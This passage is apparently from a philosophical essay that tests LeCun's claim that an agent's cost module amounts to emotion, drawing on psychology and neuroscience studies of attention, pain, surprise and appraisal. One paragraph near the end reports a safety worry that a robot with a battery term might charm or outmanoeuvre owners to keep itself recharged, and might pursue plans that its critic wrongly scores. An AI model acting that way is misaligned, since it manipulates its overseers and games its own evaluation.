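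Pleasant pictures can have the same effect. Men missed more targets after pictures of naked women than after pictures of clothed people, even when they were offered money for correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether only a picture's arousing quality matters or whether its pleasantness or unpleasantness also contributes. Either way, very good and very bad things can both capture attention, although they lie at opposite ends of a scale like LeCun's energy. A designer who wanted attention to follow the energy in this way would have to make attention respond to large departures from neutral in both directions.

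These experiments are good evidence that emotional stimuli can take attention away from a task against the viewer's wishes. But the effect lasts well under a second. Goodhew and Edwards also distinguish how emotional stimuli affect attention from how a person's emotional state does. Each participant in Edwards's first experiment saw 120 high-intensity pictures for a tenth of a second each, and it isn't plausible that they had 120 episodes of fear or disgust. So the capture of attention seems to be an early step that may or may not lead to an emotion.

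Even without emotional pictures, people can also miss things because a surprising event has drawn their attention. Liaw, Obana and colleagues (2017), in *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017*, tested 75 people for this surprise-induced blindness and found strong test–retest reliability, meaning that a person's results on two occasions were similar.

Simon thought that stimuli could lose their power to interrupt through learning, and some recent evidence fits this. In *Taming emotion's dominance in perceptual competition*, Onie, Donkin and Most (2026) trained people on 720 trials with distracting pictures. The training made no detectable difference when the target came immediately after the distractor. In a second experiment, with slightly longer gaps, exposure to unpleasant pictures seemed to weaken the effect of new ones, though the researchers are cautious about this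 result. Practice may help people recover from a distraction but not avoid it, which could explain the difference.

### Anxious people and pictures of threats

Another common test, the dot-probe task, measures whether threats draw people's attention. Two pictures appear side by side or one above the other for perhaps half a second. One shows a threat, such as an angry face, and the other is neutral. Both vanish, and a dot or a letter appears where one of them was. If people respond faster to it when it replaces the threatening picture, researchers infer that their attention was already there.

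Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues combined the results of many such studies in 2007. According to *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning*, a 2026 paper, they included over 170 studies, and anxious people's bias was 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, when threats were visible for half a second or less. Goodhew and Edwards add that the meta-analysis found the bias only in people with high trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to be anxious.

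Even if non-anxious people's attention isn't drawn to threats at all, fear may still capture attention, because a calm person who knows she is looking at a photograph of a snake is probably not afraid of it. An evaluative theorist can say that an anxious person's attention moves because she finds the picture more threatening than a calm person does, and a functional control theorist can say that her threshold for interruption is lower. The meta-analysis doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because it compares groups of people without measuring their evaluations or thresholds.

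The finding is also less secure than it once seemed. Goodhew and Edwards cite later work by Kruijt and colleagues suggesting that the bias may not be reliable even in anxious people. Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster (2014), in *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults*, tested 106 highly anxious people with five kinds of threat, including attacking dogs and pointed weapons. They found a bias towards threats in 34 per cent of them, away from threats in 20.8 per cent, and towards some kinds of threat but away from others in another 34 per cent. An average over the whole group would hide most of these differences.

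Another weakness of the task is that participants may choose to look at the threat. The dot is equally likely to appear in either place, so looking there doesn't hurt their performance overall. Emotion-induced blindness is better evidence for involuntary capture, because attending to the distractor makes people do worse. It also appears in samples that researchers haven't selected for anxiety, so it would be a mistake to conclude from Bar-Haim's result that emotional things capture only anxious people's attention.

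However, emotion-induced blindness is a poor measure of who is most easily captured. Edwards and his co-authors scored each person by subtracting accuracy after emotional pictures from accuracy after neutral ones. They divided each person's trials in half, in 5,000 different ways, and checked whether people ranked in the same order in both halves. Perfect agreement would give a reliability of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The scores had a reliability of only 0.29 for the high-intensity pictures and 0.07 for the medium ones, even though the accuracy figures themselves were fairly reliable.

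A standard formula explains how this can happen. When two measures x and y vary by about the same amount, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\rho_D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_x + \rho_y) - r_{xy}}{1 - r_{xy}}$$

where ρ_x and ρ_y are their reliabilities and r_xy is the correlation between them. In the first experiment, accuracy after neutral pictures had a reliability of 0.74, accuracy after high-intensity pictures had one of 0.67, and the two correlated at 0.57. The formula gives 0.31, close to the 0.29 that the researchers found. People who do well after neutral pictures tend to do well after emotional ones too, so subtracting removes most of the stable differences between people and leaves mostly noise.

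Edwards and his co-authors found almost no correlation between the scores and a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress. This means little, because the scores are so unreliable. Even if the true correlation were 0.5 and the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, the expected correlation would be only 0.5 × √(0.29 × 0.9), or about 0.26. The low reliability doesn't cast doubt on the average effect. A task in which nearly everyone does worse after a horrible picture shows clearly that such pictures capture attention, but it doesn't distinguish well between people because they respond so similarly.

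### Pain and surprise

Hyvärinen considers pain the strongest interrupt, and psychologists have studied its effects on other tasks for decades. The main reference is a 1999 review by Christopher Eccleston and Geert Crombez. *Pain, decisions, and actions* cites it to support the view that pain often takes priority over what a person is doing because it matters for survival. In a typical experiment, people do a task with and without painful stimulation, and researchers compare their speed and accuracy.

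People usually do worse in pain, but not at everything. According to *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, Moore and colleagues found that painful heat affected only three of the seven types of attention they tested: switching between tasks, attending to two things at once, and attention span. *Tonic pain reduces autonomic responses and EEG functional connectivity* notes that pain also tends to disrupt attention more when it is new, unpredictable or threatening. This is roughly what one would expect if pain signals emergencies, since an ache that someone has had all week gives them less new information than a sudden one.

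Mental tasks can also reduce pain. In *Inter-individual predictors of pain inhibition during performance of a competing cognitive task*, 41 healthy adults did a difficult memory task during painful heat, comparing each item with the one two places earlier. They tended to do worse when they rated the pain as stronger, but doing the task well also reduced the pain. In *Effects of Executive Functions and Cognitive Variables in Experimentally Induced Acute Pain*, people also rated pain as considerably weaker during memory tasks than at baseline, and a harder task made no significant further difference.

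These results fit Simon's theory only loosely, because someone who answers more slowly with a hot plate on her arm hasn't set her task aside. A better description is that the pain uses up some of the attention she needs for the task, an effect of the kind Beaudoin and his co-authors attributed to perturbance. An experiment on interruption in Simon's sense would have to let people stop the task. Ethical researchers always allow this, but they usually study the people who continue.

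*Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain* cites evidence that matters more for LeCun's design. It suggests that the interruption is specific to pain and that the aversiveness of a stimulus doesn't entirely determine it. If this is right, two equally unpleasant things can differ in how much they interrupt, which would support Sloman's and Beaudoin's claim that the power to get attention is separate from how bad something is. But this evidence is about pain, not an emotion.

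Surprise can interrupt people too. Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, started from the finding that surprising events briefly suppress movement throughout the body, apparently through the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps to stop actions. They recorded from the scalps of healthy people and from the subthalamic nuclei of patients with Parkinson's disease while participants held words or letters in memory. They concluded that surprise disrupts memory through the same mechanism.

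In related experiments in *Activation of Subthalamic Nucleus Stop Circuit Disrupts Cognitive Performance*, mice had to remember a location during a delay to get a reward. When a new cue replaced the usual one at the end of the delay, they responded more slowly and made more errors. Activating the stop circuit directly also made them perform worse. This is stronger evidence than a recording can provide, because the researchers caused the interruption themselves.

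An unfamiliar sound may alarm a mouse, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out emotion. But surprise without emotion seems fairly common in people. Someone who finds an unexpected word in a list will probably lose her place without being upset or pleased. So the brain probably has a general way of stopping what it is doing, which fear can use but which isn't specific to fear. This is consistent with the premise that emotions must interrupt or do something similar, since the premise allows other things to interrupt as well.

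### Noradrenaline as a reset signal

Noradrenaline is a good candidate for a chemical signal that both interrupts and reconfigures. Much of the brain's supply comes from the locus coeruleus, a nucleus in the brainstem with only about 1,500 neurons in a rat. In 2005 Sébastien Bouret and Susan Sara proposed that a burst of activity there rapidly reorganises activity in many parts of the brain, a "network reset" that lets an animal change its behaviour. Peter Dayan and Angela Yu suggested in 2006 that such bursts work as an interrupt signal for unexpected events.

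In recordings, noradrenergic neurons in the rat locus coeruleus behave much as a system that interrupts an animal for unexpected events should. *Behavioral correlates of activity of optogenetically identified locus coeruleus noradrenergic neurons* summarises earlier work in which these neurons fired in a burst when a rat saw, heard or felt something new, but soon stopped responding to it unless it predicted a reward. They also responded when the experimenter changed the rules for getting a reward, sometimes after a single trial that revealed the change.

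The main rival is the adaptive gain theory, in which the locus coeruleus works in two ways. Short bursts help the animal with its current task, while steadily raised activity makes the brain more responsive to everything and encourages the animal to try something else. This resembles Doya's proposal that noradrenaline controls how consistently a learner chooses the action that looks best. *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior*, a 2021 review, objects that the theory doesn't explain what makes the locus coeruleus switch between the two. *From pupil to the brain*, a 2023 review, still describes the triggers as unclear.

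*Explore or reset?* (2019) compared the two theories by measuring people's pupils, which widen when the locus coeruleus is active. Participants chose when to switch between mental work and leisure. Under the adaptive gain theory, their pupils should change distinctively when they stop working. But their pupils changed in much the same way when they went back to work, which fits network reset better. This evidence is indirect, because other things also affect pupils and the change may result from the decision to switch rather than cause it.

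Hardly any of these triggers is emotional. A person who returns to a spreadsheet after a break has to reorganise her thinking somewhat, but nobody would call that an emotion. The research therefore supports the existence of a reset signal but doesn't show that emotions consist in it. A functional control theorist who identified emotion with any such reset would have the same problem that Simon had with the telephone.

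The best link to emotion comes from research on stress. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes a study by Hermans and colleagues in which stress reconfigured activity across large parts of the brain. The change was smaller when people had taken a drug that blocks some noradrenaline receptors. Because the researchers intervened with a drug, this is evidence that noradrenaline helps cause the reconfiguration. To learn whether the reconfiguration is essential to the emotion, we would also want to know whether people on the drug were less distressed and whether they thought their situation was less bad.

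### Lasting states after a puff of air

Animals can't report how they feel, so biologists need other signs of emotion. In 2014 David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed looking for general properties that emotional states share across species. Four of these are:

- Scalability: a stronger or repeated stimulus produces a stronger state.
- Persistence: the state outlasts the stimulus.
- Valence: the state is positive or negative.
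- Generalisation: the state affects behaviour that has nothing to do with the stimulus.

This list doesn't include interruption. Generalisation is the item closest to reconfiguration, because a state that changes how an animal behaves in an unrelated task must have changed more than the animal's response to the original stimulus.

Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, used these properties in a study of people and mice. The work came from Karl Deisseroth's group at Stanford. A harmless puff of air on the eye causes an immediate reflex blink. In both species it also caused a slower partial closing of the eye, which continued after the puff ended. People found the puffs unpleasant, and one said, "it made me jump!"

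The researchers tested whether the slow closure was part of an emotional response by giving volunteers ketamine, an anaesthetic that blunts emotion at lower doses. Four healthy people had ketamine on one visit and salt water on another, in random order, and received 40 puffs in groups of eight on each visit. With ketamine they still blinked and noticed the puffs, but the slow closure shrank and they largely stopped describing the puffs as unpleasant.

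In mice, the slow closure built up over a series of puffs and faded gradually afterwards, so it was scalable and persistent. The puffs also made the mice seek rewards less for a while, which is evidence of generalisation. Ketamine and the related drug phencyclidine greatly reduced the slow closure but preserved the blink. Full anaesthesia abolished both.

Kauvar and colleagues then recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and from thousands of individual neurons in mice. In both species, the puff produced a fast signal that reached much of the brain, followed by slower, longer-lasting activity that was also widespread. Ketamine shortened the slower activity but left most of the fast signal intact.

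They could explain the ketamine results in mice with a mathematical model in which the drug changed only one quantity, the time that the lasting activity takes to die away. A simplified version shows why this matters so much. Suppose each puff adds an amount a to the state, the state decays with a time constant τ, and the puffs are Δ seconds apart. Just after the nth puff, the state is

$$x_n = a\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}, \qquad r = e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

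If the puffs come every 5 seconds and τ is 20 seconds, the state after eight puffs is about 3.9 times as strong as after one. If τ is only 2 seconds, it is about 1.1 times as strong, because each puff's effect has nearly worn off before the next one arrives. The mouse receives the same puffs in both cases, but only the slower system builds up a state that could affect later behavior.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an unpleasant event can put a whole brain into a different state for a time. The evidence from people is weaker than the evidence from mice. Sixteen patients had the eye puffs, but the researchers analysed the brain recordings of only seven. They excluded two patients because of how those patients had received the drug, and seven because ketamine hadn't clearly reduced the slow closure or the closure hadn't recovered afterwards. The exclusions had sensible reasons,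 such as other medicines that may weaken ketamine, but they mean that the human results describe only people in whom the drug had the expected effect on behaviour. Some of the fast activity in brain networks for emotion and attention also decreased under ketamine, so the difference between a fast signal that persists under ketamine and a slow one that doesn't is clearer in the mice.

The lasting activity is not unique to emotion either. A neutral tone also produced activity in the mice that continued after the tone ended, though not for as long as after the puff, and ketamine shortened this activity too. Kauvar and colleagues suggest that ketamine weakens the brain's general ability to sustain activity, and that the loss of emotion is one consequence. If so, emotions would need persistence but share it with other processes, perhaps including working memory.

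Under ketamine, the fast signal from the puff still reached much of the brain and people were still aware of the puff, but the emotional response mostly disappeared. This is awkward for a theory that treats emotion as broadcasting an alarm. Hyvärinen could reply that a signal can be detectable in many places without interrupting what the system is doing, and the recordings don't show whether the puffs interrupted anyone's thoughts. Theories that require a lasting change, such as Frijda's or Oatley and Johnson-Laird's, fit the result more easily.

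An evaluative theorist can accept all of this too. Ketamine shortened the lasting activity, but it also stopped people from finding the puffs unpleasant. Perhaps the drug prevented the evaluation that causes the eye closure and the lasting activity. Or perhaps finding something unpleasant requires a few seconds of sustained activity, in which case the evaluation and the reconfiguration may be partly the same process. To separate the evaluation from the reconfiguration, researchers would need a drug that shortened the lasting activity in people who still thought the puffs were bad, and would then have to ask those people whether they minded.

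## Theories on which evaluation is enough

If a drug shortened the lasting activity in someone's brain but she still thought the puffs of air were bad, an evaluative theorist would say she still had the emotion. If that is right, premise 1 of the objection to LeCun's claim is false, and it matters much less whether a cost module can interrupt anything.

### Emotions that leave nothing to do

Some emotions concern things that nobody can change. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, mentions regret and relief, which are about the past, and a reader's compassion for Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. A man who regrets not visiting his father before his father died can no longer make the visit, so his regret can't prepare him for it.

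These examples are stronger objections to Frijda and Scarantino than to Simon or Sloman. The man's regret may keep returning while he is trying to work, and if it captures his attention, it satisfies premise 1, even though there is nothing for him to do. This reply is less convincing for a mild regret that he feels once, when someone mentions his father, while still following the conversation.

Tappolet also argues that readiness to act depends on evaluation. People avoid both what they fear and what disgusts them, to protect themselves in both cases. To tell the two emotions apart, a theorist has to say that fear aims at protection from danger and disgust at protection from contamination. But someone can have such a specific aim only if she represents the thing as dangerous or contaminated. Emotions can also be mistaken in a way that a desire to get away can't. A woman who is afraid of a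 spider should stop being afraid when she learns that it is harmless, much as she should give up a false belief.

These are good reasons to think that emotions need evaluation, but they don't show that evaluation is enough. Tappolet concludes only that motivation may not be necessary and that, when present, it seems to presuppose an evaluation. A defense of LeCun that relies on the cost module alone needs a stronger theory.

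### States that rewards and punishers produce

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has a theory on which evaluation seems to be enough. In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, Rolls (2018) defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit and that have particular functions. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. The sound of a bus approaching fast is a punisher, so it produces fear.

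The emotion depends partly on what happens to the reward or punisher. Receiving a reward can produce pleasure or elation, and the end of a punisher produces relief. If an expected reward doesn't arrive, the emotion may depend on what the person can do about it. Someone who misses a promotion may be angry if she can appeal and sad if she can't.

Rolls thinks evolution would produce such states because they let genes specify goals while the animal finds the means of reaching them. A gene that made an animal jump left whenever it saw a snake would be dangerous on a narrow ledge, whereas a gene that made snake bites punishing would let the animal learn, perhaps after one bite, to avoid snakes by whatever action worked. LeCun's designer does something similar by writing the intrinsic cost and leaving the choice of actions to the planner. Rolls also thinks that habits involve little emotion, because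 a habit links a stimulus directly to a response. On his theory, LeCun's agent would be more emotional when it planned in Mode-2 than when it reacted in Mode-1.

However, Rolls includes functions as well as causes in his definition. He lists nine, and interruption isn't among them. Two of them, motivating action and allowing a flexible choice of action, are close to what a score does for a planner. Others require more than a score. Emotions change the heart rate, affect which memories come to mind, and may last for minutes or longer after the event, which helps keep the animal pursuing its goal. Rolls doesn't require every emotion to have all nine functions, so his theory probably supports LeCun. But that support depends on scores guiding action, since an evaluation that guided nothing wouldn't count as an emotion for Rolls either.

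### Value and change in value

Joost Broekens, a computer scientist, identifies emotions with a more specific quantity. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, argues that joy and distress are manifestations of the prediction error in reinforcement learning, the same sort of error that Doya connected with dopamine. In the version Broekens uses, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the present and future reward from taking action a in state s:

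$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t), \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at time t, and γ and α are the discount factor and learning rate from Doya's equations. Joy is a positive δ_t, when things have just become better than the learner expected, and distress is a negative δ_t, when they have become worse than expected.

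Suppose a delivery robot can reach the post room only by going along a corridor and then over a raised sill. The corridor gives a reward of 0. The sill jolts the robot and gives −10, and the trip ends there. With γ at 0.9, α at 0.5 and every estimate starting at 0, the errors change as the robot learns:

| Trip | Error in the corridor | Error at the sill | New value of the corridor | New value of the sill |
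|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Second | −4.5 | −5 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| After many trips | 0 | 0 | −9 | −10 |

On the first trip the jolt is a complete surprise, and the robot's distress is greatest. On the second, some of the distress comes earlier, in the corridor. After many trips the sill is just as unpleasant and the robot's estimates are at their lowest, but the errors and the distress are gone.

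Broekens treats fear as an anticipated error. Before its second trip, the robot could use a model of the world to imagine going along the corridor and over the sill, and the imagined errors of −4.5 and −5 would be its fear. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son, who climbed rocks without fear. His wife was very frightened when she held the boy at the edge of a ravine, although the climbing was objectively more dangerous. She was afraid because she imagined him falling, which the boy did not do. Babies show distress months before they show fear, which usually appears at seven or eight months. This fits the theory, but it also fits any other theory on which fear requires anticipation.

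Broekens denies that fear drives behaviour. When his wife imagines the fall, she lowers her estimate of how good the outcome will be, and the lower estimate makes her hold the boy firmly. Her fear is a manifestation of that adjustment. On this view, emotion affects action only through what a person expects to gain or lose, so nothing has to seize control of her. Broekens classes startle and rage as hard-wired "proto-emotions" rather than emotions. They are among the cases that Simon's theory explains best, so part of the dispute is over which examples a theory has to cover.

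One difficulty is that people often dread things they know all about. A patient who has had the same painful treatment every month for years may still be frightened the night before, though her estimates should have settled long ago. Broekens counts a thought as an event that can change a person's state, so he could reply that she had been thinking about something else and her outlook suddenly worsened when she remembered the appointment. The reply is plausible, but it makes her fear depend on what she happens to be thinking about.

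The direct evidence that emotions are prediction errors is limited. Broekens points out that brain areas researchers had long associated with emotion, such as the amygdala, also seem to process reward. But one area can have several functions, and prediction errors could cause emotions without being emotions themselves.

The theory also doesn't quite support LeCun. Broekens distinguishes valuing a situation from adjusting its value, and he thinks emotions get their positive or negative character from the adjustment. LeCun's cost module does the valuing. A state with an energy of 1.3 gets that score whether the agent expected it or not, just as the robot's score for the sill stays at 10. The nearest thing to distress in LeCun's agent is the critic's error, the gap between predicted and actual discomfort. The agent computes this gap when it trains the critic from memory, which may be long after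 the event. A designer could easily have the agent compute it immediately, since it already stores the costs. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014), an earlier version of the temporal-difference account, matched hope and fear with the value of a state, which is much closer to LeCun's view that fear comes from the critic's forecast.

A single error has only a sign and a size, so it can't distinguish fear from anger. In *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023) use reinforcement learning to compute three of the assessments in Scherer's component process model: how relevant an event is to the agent's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, and how much power the agent has. These are all evaluations, so an evaluative theorist can use them. LeCun's cost module, however, returns only one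 number.

### Evaluations that direct attention

In the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's belief-desire theory of emotion, a person who wants something to be true is happy when she is sure that it is and hopeful when she is unsure. If she wants it to be false, she is unhappy when she is sure that it is true and afraid when she is unsure. In a 2009 paper, Reisenzein proposed a mechanism in which two comparators automatically check each new belief, one against the person's existing beliefs and the other against her desires.

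Suppose a woman is preparing a talk on a train when the driver announces that the train will stop two stations early. She had believed it would go all the way, so the first comparator produces a signal of surprise. She had also wanted it to, so the second produces a signal of displeasure. If the signals are strong enough, she feels them, and her attention shifts to the news.

This puts Reisenzein between the two camps. He treats emotions as the results of comparisons, as an evaluative theorist would. But the comparators run without being called by her planning, which meets Simon's first requirement, and they redirect her attention, which is one of the four roles in premise 1. They don't make her abandon the talk, since after a moment she may decide she can walk the rest of the way.

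In *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues set a stricter standard than LeCun's. To say that a machine has emotions, they require its internal states to have causal roles, including effects, at least similar to those of emotions in people. They also think a precise definition of emotion is an empirical hypothesis, to be accepted or rejected along with a theory, so choosing how to use the word can't settle the dispute.

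Evaluations also direct attention in a program described by Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*. They built Scherer's appraisals into Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents, and put the agent in a maze like the one in Pac-Man. The agent could see only the four squares next to it. It worked roughly like this:

1. It appraised each direction for suddenness, unpredictability, pleasantness and relevance to its goal.
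2. It chose one direction to attend to, at random but with a strong preference for those with extreme appraisals.
3. It appraised that direction further, for example for whether it helped with the goal and whether the agent had any control over it. All these appraisals together made up its current emotion.
4. It combined the emotion with a mood, which moved a tenth of the way towards the current emotion in each cycle and slowly faded. The result was its feeling.
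5. If every open direction led away from the goal, it set itself a subgoal that allowed a detour. During a detour it could give up, and it was exponentially more likely to do so as a negative feeling became more intense.

Intensity depended partly on expectation. The programmers multiplied an average of the other appraisals by a surprise factor

$$(1 - P)(1 - D) + PD$$

where P is how probable the agent thought its prediction was and D is how far the outcome differed from it. If the agent was 90 per cent sure that the way ahead was open and was badly wrong, with D at 0.8, the factor is 0.74. If it was nearly right, with D at 0.1, the factor is 0.18. So here, as for Broekens and Reisenzein, the same setback produces a stronger emotion when the agent didn't expect it.

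The researchers ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. Walls along the route drew the agent's attention, and it took longer to finish. It sometimes gave up in mazes that required detours. In a maze with no route to the goal, it gave up a little sooner than it did when it failed the hardest solvable maze. The maze with no route was also the only one where negative feelings outweighed positive ones.

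That is sensible behaviour, but Marinier and colleagues didn't compare the agent with one that had no feelings, and they say that a program could give up on goals without having emotions. They used feelings to decide when to stop, not as a reward to learn from. The claim about learning comes from related work. Marinier's thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* (2008), looks at using emotion as a source of reward and to set the learning rate and the amount of exploration automatically. Laird (2008) says in *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that using the intensity of feelings as reward "significantly speeds learning", but doesn't say by how much.

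The agent in the maze had no separate alarm. Its evaluations shifted its attention and could end its pursuit of a goal because the programmers had connected them to those choices. If the programmers had cut the connection between feeling and giving up, the agent would have gone on searching the impossible maze for ever, though it would still have had appraisals that the researchers' program labelled "anxiety". An evaluative theorist can say that such an agent has the functional counterpart of anxiety but does not use it, whereas a functional control theorist will say that only the label is left.

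### Ordinary weighing of outcomes

The psychologist Agnes Moors gives evaluation an even larger role. In *Demystifying Emotions* (2022) and earlier papers, she argues that the behaviour we call emotional usually has the same cause as other behaviour. A person notices that her situation differs from what she wants, and she considers what she could do about it. She then tends towards the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are:

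$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Moors thinks this weighing can be fast and automatic, so an action can be impulsive without coming from a special emotional mechanism.

Suppose a driver nearly hits a cyclist, who can shout at him or ride on. Riding on has a value of 0. Shouting has a 50 per cent chance of getting an apology, worth 4 to her, and a 10 per cent chance of starting a fight, worth −10. Its expected utility is 2 − 1 = 1, so she shouts. If the driver looks violent and the chance of a fight is 30 per cent, the expected utility of shouting is 2 − 3 = −1, so she rides on. On Moors's account the same process produced both actions, though an observer would probably say that she lost her temper in the first case and controlled it in the second.

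This is very close to planning by cost. If an outcome's cost is its utility with the sign reversed, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the lowest expected cost. One minor difference is that LeCun's basic procedure scores a single predicted course of events, while Moors's cyclist weighs several by their probability. Moors's theory suggests that LeCun's agent already does most of what people do when they act in anger or fear.

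But the agent does the same thing when it chooses the shortest way across an empty room. If ordinary weighing explains emotional and unemotional actions equally well, it gives us no reason to call some of the agent's states emotions. Moors accepts a similar conclusion about people, since she doubts that "emotion" picks out a distinct kind of process. LeCun could adopt her account of action, but he would then struggle to say what an agent with the "equivalent of emotions" has that any other planner lacks.

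Moors's account has most difficulty with people who act against their own judgement. Regular Matt, the bank worker in Scarantino's example, remembers that he should stand still in front of the tiger but can't make himself do it. Moors can say that he also makes a second, faster estimate, which favours running, and that this estimate determines what he does. That may be true, but she would then have to explain why the faster estimate prevails, and control precedence is one possible explanation. The men who missed targets after erotic pictures, even with money at stake, raise a similar problem, because she would have to say that looking was worth more to them than the money.

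### The calm assessor

A functional control theorist can try to separate evaluation from emotion with a thought experiment. An insurance assessor at her desk works out that the river has a 30 per cent chance of flooding a certain house by morning, and that a flood would destroy nearly everything in it. The owner, who is at the window watching the water rise, believes the same. If asked how bad the situation was, they would give the same answer. Yet the owner is afraid and the assessor isn't, so the theorist concludes that evaluation isn't enough for emotion.

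The evaluative theorist answers that only evaluations that bear on one's own concerns count. Broekens requires an assessment of "personal relevance", and on the judgemental theories that Tappolet describes, to be afraid of something is to judge that it threatens oneself. In Broekens's terms, the forecast makes the owner's prospects much worse but doesn't change the assessor's. One's own concerns can include other people's safety, as when his wife was afraid for her son. If the assessor feels a little sorry for the owner, that suggests she cares a little about what happens to the owner.

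This answer works for LeCun's agent too. The intrinsic cost scores the agent's own joints and battery, and the agent changes its plans to avoid high scores, so it isn't in the assessor's position.

The control theorist can change the example so that the assessor reads the address and sees that the house is hers. She phones her husband, asks him to carry the photographs upstairs, and goes on to the next file with her usual care. Her neighbour hears the same forecast, can't finish a sentence, and forgets where she has put her keys. As with the two Matts, the evaluative theorist may suspect that the women differ in how well they think they can cope or how much they mind. That explanation fails if both women say they would pay the same amount to stop the flood and rate their chances of coping the same.

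Broekens has a better reply. Perhaps the assessor took account of the risk when she bought a house by a river, so the forecast hardly changes what she expects, while her neighbour had never thought about it. They would then agree about how bad the situation is, but the neighbour's expectations would have fallen further. The control theorist can remove this difference only by supposing that the forecast surprised them equally.

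The evaluative theorist then has two options left. One is to say that the assessor hasn't really taken in the news. But if the only evidence for this is that she stays calm, then taking in the news means being disrupted by it, and the theorist has accepted premise 1 in different words. The other option is to say that she is afraid but composed, as a pilot might say of himself after an emergency landing. But such a pilot usually remembers having to hold something back, such as an urge to let go of the controls, whereas the assessor had nothing to hold back. It seems more natural to say that she wasn't afraid.

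The same test gives a different result for relief. At midnight the river falls, and the assessor hears that her house is safe. She is glad, tells her husband so, and goes back to her files. Nobody would deny that she was relieved just because she carried on working.

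## What the cost module does to the rest of the agent

The assessor's calm suggests that fear, at least, requires more than an evaluation. A defender of LeCun can grant this but dispute the objection's premise 2, that a cost module only scores states. Several other modules in LeCun's agent use the score. If none did, it would clearly not be an emotion, so we need to see what it changes in those modules.

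### Where the score goes

The actor makes the most direct use of the score. To improve a plan, it needs to know how the energy would change if it acted slightly differently. The agent works this out backwards, from the cost through the world model to the action:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

The cost module provides the first factor, which is how much the energy depends on the predicted state s. The world model provides the second, which is how much that state depends on the action a.

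Suppose a robot is carrying a bowl of soup to a table two metres away, and its action is its speed a, in metres per second. The world model predicts that the soup will slosh by s = 3a centimetres. The energy is 0.1s² for the sloshing plus 2 − a for the distance left after one second, so at 1 metre per second it is 1.9. The gradient there is 0.8, which is 0.6 × 3 for the sloshing minus 1 for the distance. Since the gradient is positive, going slower would lower the energy, and the actor settles on about 0.56 metres per second, where the energy is 1.72. The gradient is computed through the world model, but the actor uses it to change only the plan, so the world model stays the same.

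The score also has slower effects, because it trains the critic and, indirectly, the policy modules. In LeCun's design, the agent can store states it has only imagined, so the critic could learn to assign high energy to walking fast with soup before the robot has spilled any.

LeCun adds that the gradient can travel back through the world model and perception for learning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the design for general readers, also describes modules that pass gradient information upstream. It isn't obvious what perception should learn from the energy. If the agent adjusted its perception only to lower the energy, it could learn to represent a hot stove as a cold one. Fear tends to make people more sensitive to possible threats, as when someone alone at night starts to notice faint rustling. LeCun's training method makes representations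 keep as much information about the input as possible, which would work against such errors, but he doesn't explain how the agent would balance keeping information with lowering the energy.

### Choosing as a form of control

If "only scores" means that the score doesn't affect control, premise 2 is false. In Mode-2, the agent always begins the lowest-cost plan it has found. If a designer gave two robots the same world model and actor but added a term for human company to one robot's cost module, that robot might spend the afternoon in the kitchen with the cooks while the other sat at its charger. LeCun prefers to specify behaviour this way rather than program a response to each situation, because an agent with an objective can adapt to unexpected events.

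People who worry about the design's safety argue that a robot with a hunger term might work out that its owners could refuse to recharge it, and then try to charm or outmanoeuvre them. The actor would also tend to choose plans that the cost module's critic wrongly scored as good, because it has no other way to tell a good plan from a bad one. If these worries are justified, a term as simple as a battery reading could produce long and devious plans that no designer wrote. But the robot could carry out all of these plans without anything interrupting its planning, so Simon would have called this motivation rather than emotion.

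The score can even change some of the agent's goals. LeCun wants agents to plan at several levels, with each upper-level action setting a target for the level below. Suppose a robot is going to an office and plans to catch a train. If its world model predicts that the train won't run, the upper-level plan with the lowest score may be to take a bus, and the lower level will start planning the walk to the bus stop. The subtask has changed, but the robot is still going to the office, because a high-level objective defines the overall task. LeCun describes no way for a high score to replace that task with another.

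He also says that an agent may need "intrinsic motivation modules that drive attention" towards things it can't yet predict well. A plan can include where to look, so a curiosity term could make a robot turn its camera towards an unfamiliar machine. This is a limited exception to the claim that the cost module never directs attention, because the robot looks at the machine only if looking is part of its best plan. By contrast, someone who hears a window break while reading listens without having planned to.

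The planner also responds only to differences between plans. If a danger adds the same amount c to the cost F of every plan, then

$$\arg\min_a\,[F(a) + c] = \arg\min_a F(a)$$

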